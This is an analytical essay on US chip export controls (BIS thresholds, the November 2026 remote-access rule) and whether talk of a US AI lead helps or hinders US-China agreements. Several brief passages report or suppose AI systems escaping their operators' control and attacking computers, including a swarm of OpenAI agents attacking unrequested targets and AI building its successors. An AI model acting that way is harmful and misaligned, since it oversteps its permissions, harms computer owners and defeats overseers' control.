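# Do US-lead rhetoric and chip export controls undercut US-China AI agreements?

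## The chip controls, the language of a US lead and the agreements at stake

US chip export controls bar anyone from supplying China with advanced AI chips, or the tools for making them, without a government licence, which officials often refuse. The US government introduced the controls in October 2022 and has revised them several times since. They target compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. Most compute comes from specialised chips in data centres, and Nvidia, an American company, is the leading supplier of those chips.

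Over the same years, many American politicians and AI executives have described AI as a race that the United States, or a group of democracies, must win. Many people who worry about AI safety agree with this language ("lead rhetoric" for short) and support the chip controls. Many of them also hope for a US-China agreement on the most dangerous uses of AI, since a limit that only one of the two leading AI powers kept would have little effect.

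Critics argue that if Washington declares it must win the AI race and withholds chips to make sure it does, Beijing will see any proposed limit on AI as a trap to keep China in second place, and will refuse to sign.

Defenders answer that the lead makes a deal possible, an argument that Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) brought to a wide audience. They reason that a country that is ahead and controls something its rival needs has something to offer and a way to punish cheating.

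### What needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls and decides licence applications. A chip needs a licence if its performance is above a set threshold, regardless of its maker or name. BIS measures performance by total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so multiplying by length keeps the score about the same whichever speed the manufacturer advertises. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, the figure in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

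The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the main threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 in October 2023, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). It also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from getting around the threshold by wiring together many smaller chips. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls under the strictest tier if its density is 5.92 or more. A lower tier covers some chips from 2,400 TPP upwards and some denser ones from 1,600. The November 2026 rule did not change these technical parameters, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

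China may still be able to obtain a chip above the threshold, depending on how BIS treats the licence application. For most controlled chips, BIS applies a presumption of denial, meaning it refuses the application unless the applicant shows a good reason to approve it. But A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes an exception for certain less powerful chips bound for China, which BIS reviews case by case. These chips are only relatively less powerful, since the exception, which dates from January 2026, covers Nvidia's H200, whose TPP is the same as the H100's and more than three times the licence threshold.

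The H200 is the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may currently buy with US permission. (AMD's MI325X, which falls under the same policy, has a higher rated performance, at 20,919 TPP.) Washington has never approved sales to China of Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, and the H200 is two generations behind the newest one, Rubin, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for H200 sales: shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to US customers, an independent laboratory in the US must test the chips, and Chinese buyers must screen their own customers. Chips that pass through the US on the way to China also incur a 25% tariff.

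These quantities are substantial. By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 21 applications covering 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips for companies with ties to China, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). The sellers had asked for more than 3.4 million. But chips approved in Washington may not reach Chinese data centres, because Beijing runs its own import licensing. That licensing held some 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, and in November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them. "The best chip China may buy" therefore describes what US law allows, and is a poor guide to which chips Chinese companies have.

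### What the chip-tool controls add

China could try to make the chips it cannot buy, so BIS has restricted both. BIS says its October 2023 rules limit China's ability to "both purchase advanced computing chips and manufacture advanced chips". Companies outside the US make many of the tools needed to manufacture chips, so BIS uses the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology.

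In December 2024 the United States greatly expanded the doctrine. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the new version covers foreign chip-making equipment containing any integrated circuit of US origin, and that BIS tells exporters to presume all such equipment contains one. Exporters then need a licence to send a listed group of tools anywhere in China. For nearly all other controlled tools, the restriction applies only to factories that BIS has singled out because they make advanced chips or are about to. The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor.

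In a negotiation, the United States could reverse a concession on chips more easily than one on chipmaking tools. Washington can reopen chip sales by changing its licence policy, as it did in January 2026, and can close them again just as quickly. Chinese factories would need years to turn new tools into competitive AI chips, but Washington could not take the tools back once they were installed. An offer to relax the tool controls would probably be worth more to Beijing, and do more harm to the United States if the deal later failed.

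### The remote-access rule of November 2026

For several years, the controls stopped Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips but not from renting time on them in someone else's data centre, often in Malaysia or elsewhere in Southeast Asia. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, is an attempt to close this gap.

The rule contains two separate licence requirements. One depends on who uses the chips and applies everywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, a "significant volume" of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. The regulation defines this volume as more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the total TPP of all the chips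 in question.

Twelve million sounds like a lot. Divided by 15,832 it comes to 757.96, so the 758th H100 takes a data centre over the line. National Law Review did the same sum for other chips:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 223 |

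That is a small cluster by current standards. For scale, *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimates that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. Its authors call their figures illustrative.

An operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading customers over several buildings, because the count covers all "linked data centres", and a digital link is enough for facilities to qualify. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes them as networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

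Suppose a supplier wants to ship 2,000 H100s to a Japanese-owned data centre in Japan, and Chinese companies will rent 700 of them. Their access comes to about 11.1 million TPP, so the supplier needs no licence under the new control. If the same owner has a linked site where Chinese customers use another 100 H100s, the total rises to about 12.7 million and the supplier needs a licence. It would also need one if those 100 chips were used by a Singaporean firm training a model for a Chinese one, because the rule covers indirect access too.

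A supplier's obligations depend largely on what it "knows". In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS expects suppliers to obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers. If the data centre won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knew. Obligations also continue after the sale, so an operator that starts renting to Chinese companies a year after delivery and exceeds the threshold must apply for a licence itself.

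The other requirement depends on where the chips go. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the end user is, because BIS considers the risk of chips being diverted from these countries to China unacceptably high. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, as long as the exporter files monthly reports.

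WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the worldwide control on renting has no such exemption. An American cloud company could receive H100s in Indonesia without the country licence and still need permission to rent 800 of them to a Chinese customer. The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay in the country are not exports. As now worded, it would let a Chinese firm rent chips in Virginia that would require a licence in Malaysia, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to deal with this.

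Operators that already exceeded the rule's threshold when it appeared have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. BIS will decide case by case, so nobody outside the government yet knows how strict the rule will be in practice. The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or videos for a user. This exemption is not quite settled, because Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points to a passage in the preamble under which operators who serve such systems will need a licence after the 90 days.

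BIS may not have the power to do all this. It used to advise companies that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, and it supported a bill, which Congress has not enacted, to give it authority over remote access. BIS now also maintains that a 2023 rule already required a licence where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute. Morrison Foerster calls its assertions about past deployments "contestable". A court could strike down part of the remote-access rule before the United States had traded it for Chinese concessions.

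### Leading, saying so, and holding the other side back

The US approach has at least three parts that could affect diplomacy in different ways, though people on both sides of the dispute tend to speak of it as one thing.

The US lead is the margin by which American models, or the compute behind them, are ahead of China's. Some of this lead would exist without any export rule, because American companies design the chips and spend heavily on data centres. Lead rhetoric is talk about that margin. Denial is the act of refusing chips and tools to a rival, which puts the rival at a disadvantage.

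Official and legal documents give different reasons for the chip controls, including US leadership, national security and slowing China's progress. BIS (2026) announced the remote-access rule with a statement that the United States is "the global leader" in the technology, but the rule's text gives military and intelligence reasons, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Lawyers also described the purpose of earlier rules differently. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) identified continued American leadership in AI as the main concern of the October 2023 package. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* described the aim of the December 2024 rules as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its chip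 industry. These aims are different, since a country can pursue leadership by improving its own technology without delaying another country, but the same licensing requirement can serve both.

Chip controls, the US lead and talk of that lead do not always go together. When BIS made H200 sales to China possible, the official in charge, Jeffrey Kessler, said that selling the chip there would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". He was using the language of a US lead to defend looser controls. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for the change, arguing that shutting American firms out of China could help their Chinese competitors. If he was right, the controls may eventually shrink the lead. A government could also withhold chips on narrow military grounds without ever mentioning a race.

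Rhetoric, chip controls and China's weaker position could each undercut agreements, and the remedy depends on which of them does, if any. If rhetoric is the problem, Washington could change its speeches and keep every control, giving up almost nothing. If the controls are the problem, politer speeches won't help, because Beijing will watch what BIS does with the licences. And if a weaker state simply won't accept limits while it is behind, neither softer rhetoric nor more H200s would persuade China to negotiate, unless the US let it catch up. The critics' argument is strongest when all three make agreement harder, but evidence that one does harm is not evidence that the others do.

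The distinction also matters to defenders. Their argument depends on the US having a lead and, insofar as chips are what the US would offer in an agreement, on withholding them from China. It is much less clear that it depends on anyone announcing that America must win.

### Four things an agreement could be

"Agreement" is an equally broad term. The weakest kind is a dialogue, meaning regular official talks that bind neither side. It takes some officials' time and may cause a little political embarrassment.

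An incident channel requires more. It is an agreed line through which each government warns the other of a serious AI incident, such as an AI system that has escaped its operators' control and is attacking computers abroad. Each government must be willing to admit quickly to a rival that something has gone wrong, though neither has to slow anything down.

In a declaration, the two governments state a rule, jointly or in parallel statements. For example, both might say that humans, never an AI system, will control nuclear weapons. A declaration provides no way to check compliance, so each side relies on the other's word or on the other's interest in keeping the rule.

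The strongest is a verified limit: a binding cap on AI development or compute that each side can check the other is keeping. Here both governments would give up capability they could otherwise have had, and both would have to let the rival see enough to be satisfied. (The order, from weak to strong, is by how much each side takes on. An incident channel that people use in an emergency might well do more good than a declaration that everyone forgets.)

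Evidence about one level of agreement doesn't carry over easily to another. If the two governments hold talks on AI in a year when Washington tightens its chip controls, that shows the controls don't prevent talks. It provides almost no evidence about whether the two could agree to a verified limit, because rivals who would never accept inspectors will still send diplomats to a meeting.

A government's decision to walk out of talks also doesn't necessarily mean that it would refuse a limit it badly wanted. Talks are easy to hold and therefore easy to cancel, so a government may walk out of ones it never valued much to protest against a new control. The absence of a verified limit is also hard to interpret, because even two governments on excellent terms would have to work out how to count each other's chips and how to learn what they were used for.

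Another, more specific reason to keep the levels apart is that chips have almost no bearing on whether a hotline works but are exactly what a cap on compute would count. The critics' worry about a trap is most concrete here, because a cap that held both countries at their present amounts of compute would make permanent a gap that US controls had helped to create. But the defenders' argument is also strongest at this level, because a government that makes a real concession wants one in return, and access to chips could plausibly be that concession.

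### The evidence, from the general to the direct

Nobody can rerun the years since 2022 without the chip controls, so the question has to be answered with several kinds of evidence, some of which fit the case more closely than others.

Formal models of racing and bargaining are the most general, since they show what two rivals would do under stated assumptions, whatever the technology. They are good for exposing arguments that don't follow from their premises, but they can't be used to tell which assumptions describe Washington and Beijing. Past arms talks involve real governments, some of which negotiated while one side was denying technology to the other, but the weapons and states were different. Statistical studies of sanctions cover many more cases but group together very different ones. Survey experiments on rivalry can isolate the effect of a message, but they test it on respondents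 rather than on the leaders who would sign an agreement.

Statements by Chinese officials and scholars are more direct evidence, because the critics' claim depends on what people in Beijing believe. But officials choose their public words for an audience, and a government that wants the controls lifted has good reason to say they obstruct cooperation.

The record of chip controls and AI diplomacy from October 2022 to December 2026 is the most direct evidence, because it concerns the countries, technology and policies in question. But it is a single case covering only four years, and much else was happening at the time. BIS issued the remote-access rule on the day President Trump left for Asia. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that he expected to meet Xi Jinping there "amid a fragile truce on trade". If the meeting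 was cancelled or went well, that could be due as much to tariffs as to chips.

The defenders' claim also depends on two factual questions that studies of diplomacy can't settle. One is how large the American lead is and how badly China needs American chips, because the controls give the US little leverage if China can do without those chips. The other is whether the methods used to apply the controls, such as counting TPP and checking who rents computing power, could help verify and enforce an agreement.

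## The argument that a lead makes agreement possible

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that AI could match people at complex office work as soon as 2027, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would follow. According to Lawfare, he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this thesis.

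His chapter on China, *The free world must prevail*, is largely about military power. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the technology gap in the 1991 Gulf War, when the US-led coalition lost 292 soldiers and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He also fears that a dictator with superintelligence could hold power permanently, and he concludes that the United States "must win".

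Aschenbrenner doesn't think a safety treaty could spare the two countries this contest. He calls the idea "fanciful" because a government that understands how dangerous superintelligence is will also understand how much power it offers. Both governments would therefore start to take a treaty seriously just when each most wanted to win. They would also have good reason to fear cheating. Arms control in the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so either side would have gained little by secretly building more. If both had gone down to zero, the first to build a few would have dominated the other. Aschenbrenner thinks an AI treaty would be as fragile as a world with zero nuclear weapons, since a country that secretly raced ahead for a few months might gain an irreversible advantage.

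Aschenbrenner therefore wants the United States to offer China a deal only once it is clear that America will "decisively win". The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety norms and a ban on spreading the most dangerous technology. He models this on the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries accepted the rules in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology, and American military power backed the arrangement. He thinks China's leaders would sign because they would know they could no longer win.

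This looks more like a peace settlement than a verified limit. Aschenbrenner mentions no cap on American AI, and he gives China no way to check what the United States is doing. Chips also matter less to his plan than his praise for the chip controls suggests. In 2024 he thought China had a reasonable chance of making good enough chips in large numbers within a few years, and he worried more about Chinese spies stealing algorithms from American AI companies. He doesn't include chips in what he would offer Beijing.

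### The safety-minded version

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a similar "entente strategy" in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Mateusz, who criticised the strategy in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes its main elements. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in AI and use it to gain "robust military superiority". It would then offer the benefits of AI to "a wider and wider group of countries" in return for their support.

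Amodei had warned for years about the dangers of an AI race, and in early 2025 ChinaTalk asked him how he had come to support export controls. He replied that the two positions "aren't really opposed", because his worry about a race was that the United States and China might be equally matched. He called the controls "existentially important" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay he wrote after the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American models at lower cost. When Washington moved to allow H200 sales a year later, he told an interviewer that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

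Anthropic's May 2026 policy memo, *2028*, gives the fullest statement of the safety-minded case. It describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation (training a model on another model's answers), and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Washington has done nothing and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

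Anthropic believes a close race would be worse for safety than a large US lead, because companies with a rival just behind them would feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to pass safety rules "for fear of falling behind". It also argues that the chances of productive talks with China "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". In its preferred scenario for 2028, the United States has gained "significant leverage" to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance, trade and other matters. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would profit from the policies it recommends. That is a good reason to check its facts, but the argument could still be sound.

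Four months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down because AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026), the agreement with authoritarian governments would limit military uses of biology and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves.

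In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China, and to act against smuggling and the renting of chips abroad, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He evidently sees no conflict between the two requests. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) describes the international step as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

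### From withheld chips to a signed deal

Put together, the argument has four links:

1. Refusing China chips and chip-making tools widens the US lead.
2. The lead lets the United States slow down for safety without China overtaking it.
3. The lead also makes China worse off for as long as there is no deal.
4. China therefore bargains, and keeps to what it signs.

Withholding chips will widen the US lead only if a shortage of compute is what holds China back and Chinese companies can't make up the shortage by manufacturing chips, smuggling them or renting them abroad. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chip-making tools "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimates in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that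 much tighter controls could stretch the lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden.

Anthropic says Chinese models stayed so close through more than three years of controls because of smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. It may well be right, but this explanation makes it hard to test whether the controls work. If a wide gap is evidence that they work and a narrow gap is evidence that they need tightening, no gap could count against them. A better test would be whether the lead grows after Washington closes a particular loophole, and the remote-access rule may eventually allow such a test.

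The size of the lead the United States needs in order to slow down depends on what slowing down involves. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in compute at about ten to one, and estimates that the measures safety campaigners ask for would cost perhaps 1 or 2%. If that is correct, the United States could adopt ordinary testing rules and still stay ahead, even with a much smaller lead.

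Slowing the development of AI itself uses up far more of a lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply to the September essay, reports Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety work. By his rule, a country that is eight months ahead can't slow down that much unless China slows down too. The 12- to 24-month lead in Anthropic's memo would be just about enough.

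American companies would also have to slow down together, because a lead over China gives no extra time to a company whose closest competitor is American. Amodei's proposal for coordination within democracies would address this, but he concedes that some forms of it are legally difficult and would need government support.

Even if all this works, the United States can't use the same part of its lead both to slow down for safety and to bargain with China. Aschenbrenner writes of "cashing in" parts of the lead to get safety right, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment. If the United States were 18 months ahead and slowed down enough to lose a year while China continued at full speed, it would begin negotiations only six months ahead. McGuire thinks today's eight-month lead is too small to make China bargain, so by his reasoning the slowdown would have removed the leverage.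 The United States could negotiate first and slow down afterwards, but that would delay the extra safety work.

The lead gives the United States leverage only if China would lose something by refusing a deal, believes that signing would stop the loss, and has no better response. In Aschenbrenner's account, countries that are behind would have only a limited time before the leader pulled away for good, and their incentive to attack its data centres would be "tremendous". He would offer China a deal partly to prevent such "last-ditch military attempts". A lead that makes a deal more attractive to China therefore also makes attacking more attractive, and the argument works only if China prefers the deal. Bauschard objects that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window".

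### Maximum pressure and what it would buy

McGuire gives the most detailed account of why China would bargain. He wrote it shortly before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, when the two governments were considering regular talks on AI. He accepts that both countries want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. But he thinks China is more afraid of falling further behind than of terrorists with AI, and that it treats safety talks as a way to get American technology. He argues that as long as China believes it can catch up, it won't accept limits that would prevent that.

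McGuire considers three ways to change this. Washington could loosen the chip controls, let China catch up, and hope it behaves well. It could wait for an AI emergency as frightening as the Cuban Missile Crisis. Or it could hold talks only about safety, refuse to discuss export controls, and meanwhile close every gap in those controls. He recommends the third course, which he calls "maximum pressure". He doesn't expect it to produce an agreement soon, but he wants it to create the conditions for one "down the road".

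He expects that Beijing would want negotiations that put "even modest constraints" on American AI if it saw a wide and growing US lead and thought American AI was a serious danger to China. He also expects that Beijing would be more likely to keep its promises, because it would expect superior American models to detect any cheating. He says nobody could verify an agreement today, so his plan relies on future AI systems to do it.

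The concession McGuire has in mind is a limit on American AI, not the sale of chips. His colleague Sebastian Mallaby would consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact, but McGuire, like Amodei, wants to keep them. Both men argue that the controls produce the lead and that the lead makes China want a deal. This differs from the usual picture of the defenders' case, in which Washington holds back chips now to trade them later.

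This argument depends heavily on what the United States offers. Pressure persuades someone to comply only if complying brings relief. If the chip controls would stay in place whatever China signed, China would gain only the limits on American AI. Those "modest" limits may not be worth much to a country that has just accepted limits of its own while far behind. China would also have to trust the United States to observe them, and McGuire says less about how a weaker China would detect American cheating than about how the United States would detect Chinese cheating.

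His historical example doesn't quite support him, either. He points out that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and then produced two agreements within nine months. By his account, a shared fright led to the agreements, which is closer to the option of waiting for an emergency than to maximum pressure.

A country with a large advantage may also gain less from it than it expects. Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still didn't get the political results it wanted, and that its advantage over China is much smaller. He distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would let a country impose its terms on everyone, from one that merely improves its bargaining position. Aschenbrenner's deal assumes that the advantage is decisive. If it only improves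 America's bargaining position, Washington will have to compromise, and the deal's supporters need to say what Washington would give up.

### Whether a country that is ahead still wants limits

At the Beijing summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would begin talks on AI. In remarks quoted by Domino Theory, he added that he doubted they would be having "the same discussions" if China, rather than the United States, had such a lead. He didn't say what part the chip controls played in keeping the United States ahead. The administration had loosened those controls four months before the summit to allow H200 sales.

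Nobody can check what China would have done if it had been ahead. But if Bessent means that a leading country has little reason to discuss limits, his remark weakens the argument that a US lead makes agreement possible, because the United States is the country that is ahead. Defenders of that argument need to show that an American government would behave differently from the Chinese one he imagines.

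President Trump's behaviour gives this argument limited support. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later that month he and Xi agreed to set up an incident channel and continue regular talks. Trump believes he is winning, and so far he has accepted the two kinds of agreement that require the smallest concessions but rejected a slowdown.

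Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, has an explanation that fits this better than Bessent's. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, quotes him as saying that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions. A president who thought he was losing might worry that talks would look like weakness. Chan also called a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

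Chan's point is more believable than the full argument because it is only about how an American president feels, so it doesn't depend on Beijing doing anything. It does depend on the president's confidence, but Trump stayed confident after allowing chip sales, so the point gives no particular support to strict controls.

The defenders answer that a leader would want limits because some of the danger comes from its own AI systems. If a company loses control of a model, its country's lead does little to protect the victims. Amodei, for example, is near the front and asks for restraint. In November he proposed American legislation with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", meaning limits on how far AI can go in building better versions of itself without people in charge. He also says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the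 sake of its mission.

McGuire sees a similar opportunity for governments. According to Domino Theory, he argues that a large lead would leave the United States free to write the AI rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. This would avoid the problem of a leader with no interest in limits, provided that Congress passed the rules. But Washington can't offer Beijing a restriction in exchange for concessions if American companies must obey it anyway. To preserve its bargaining value, Congress would have to make part of the law conditional on China doing the same.

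A leading country's motive to agree also depends on the kind of limit. It will nearly always want to keep dangerous technology from spreading to others. Aschenbrenner's deal and Bessent's hope of keeping models away from "nonstate actors" both have this aim. It will want a limit on itself only if it is afraid of what it is building. Amodei is afraid, and hopes that others will be. A lead doesn't create that fear, and a government that is ahead may find the fear easier to put off.

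### When the United States would spend the lead

Aschenbrenner is the clearest about timing. He would make the offer once America's victory was certain. The United States would then need China's agreement less than ever, though he thinks it would still want to avoid a dangerous standoff. He gives "say 2 years" as an example of a healthy lead, but he doesn't explain how Washington would know it had won or how it would convince Beijing.

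McGuire's lead of 18 to 24 months is an estimate of what tighter controls could achieve. He doesn't say that Washington should make an offer once it has that lead. His condition for an agreement is that the Chinese government believes the gap is wide and "rapidly expanding". But while the gap is expanding, the United States can expect better terms next year than this year, so someone in Washington will always have a good argument for waiting.

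Anthropic does not say in its memo when the United States should trade any of its lead. It objects to the word "race" because the word suggests a finish line, and it predicts "an ongoing contest for advantage" instead. That view of technology is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with negotiating after victory. If the contest has no end, there is no victory after which Aschenbrenner's offer could be made. In Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, the American lead is 12 to 24 months and still growing.

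Amodei comes closest to avoiding the problem, because he doesn't make diplomacy wait. He writes that the steps of his plan need not happen strictly in order, and in November he welcomed the agreement on an incident channel. His rule about slowing down by no more than the lead is also the only one of these proposals that ties the amount of restraint to the size of the lead. But the rule covers only what democracies do on their own, and it doesn't specify what Beijing would get for joining in. According to Infobae, he told CBS News that the "hardest dilemma" was what to do if China kept going while Western companies slowed down. On his account, the lead is mainly insurance against that outcome.

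Negotiators rarely say in advance what terms they would accept, and these writers may have left theirs vague for that reason. But as long as nobody in Washington has said what the lead is for or when it would be enough, Beijing cannot tell whether the United States means to trade its lead or keep it. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, complains that Anthropic never explains why cooperation on safety would survive "sharper competitive denial" in the meantime.

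## The argument that seeking a lead closes off agreement

Other critics of the lead strategy share Triolo's doubts about cooperation with China but disagree about what undermines it. Some blame the way Americans talk about AI, others the attempt to get decisively ahead, and others the chip controls.

Triolo also objects to what he takes to be the purpose of the lead. In a comment on the newsletter Hyperdimensional, written before Anthropic's memo, he attacked the idea that democratic AI must win so that the West can force regime change in China. He attributed this idea to Amodei, who has not put it so bluntly. But Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, quotes Amodei as wanting to get adversaries to "give up competing with democracies" and hoping for an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so a Communist government could reasonably find the phrase alarming.

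McGuire comes closest to answering this argument. He says that even tighter controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety", according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Triolo also thinks some agreement is possible despite the controls. He thinks official talks could set up a way to manage crises, with red lines on AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological risks and the theft of models. McGuire offers much less reassurance about a verified limit, which he doesn't expect soon under any policy.

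### How talk of a race could start one

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. If Washington treats AI as a race, it spends more to win. Beijing sees the spending as a sign of hostile intent and speeds up its own work, and Washington then takes China's response as proof that the race was real. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to make itself safer looks like a threat to another, which responds in kind.

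Arbel and Tokson call a lead "worth having" and would pursue it through chip design, data centres and electricity supply. But they think nobody can win permanently, because AI development has no end point and rivals quickly copy each other's discoveries. In September 2024, for example, OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason through a problem before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later.

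That example is better evidence about leads than about rhetoric. If OpenAI had released o1 without anyone in Washington mentioning a race, DeepSeek would have had the same reason to copy it. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an online essay, similarly argues that once the United States had the atomic bomb, other countries were bound to want it, above all the Soviet Union. In both cases the rival was responding to an achievement, and milder rhetoric would have changed little.

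Words could still matter by changing what a rival expects. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. If Washington considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will build. If Beijing is in the same position and American leaders say they must win, Beijing may raise its estimate that they will build from 20% to nearly 100%. Almost any risk of losing control will then look worth taking. But the speeches will add little if Beijing already expects the United States to build because of the size of American data centres.

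Most of the rhetoric that Arbel and Tokson collect was aimed at Americans. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration used the race to justify cutting regulation, and Senator Ted Cruz used it to argue against European-style rules. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. This suggests a simpler way for rhetoric to close off agreements. Officials who tell voters that any delay means defeat will find it hard to sign a treaty that requires delay, whatever Beijing thinks. The evidence for this effect is better, because the same officials did oppose limits at home. But they may have opposed those limits for other reasons and cited China because it was a convenient argument.

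### Treating AI as a matter of national survival

Some critics explain the danger of this language with the theory of securitisation. Politicians securitise an issue when they persuade people that it threatens their survival, and so justify measures that ordinary politics wouldn't allow. If they say the nation is under threat, the natural response is to arm and get ahead, whereas a threat to humanity gives governments more reason to restrain themselves together. On this view, *Situational Awareness* does harm by presenting China as the main threat, when it could have presented superintelligence itself that way.

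The scholar Nathan Sears studied ten dangers that people have described as threats to all humanity, including nuclear weapons, climate change and AI. Governments had at least partial success with four of them: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons. He found that in the failures, the great powers put national security ahead of addressing the common danger.

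This pattern fits the critics' case, but it doesn't show that the language caused the failures. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer gave nobody a military advantage, whereas atomic bombs did. Governments may talk about national security most when they have the most to lose by giving up a technology, and those stakes would explain both the language and the failure. Two of the four successes concerned weapons, and rival blocs reached the main treaties on them during the Cold War, so governments can see a technology as a matter of national security and still agree to limit it.

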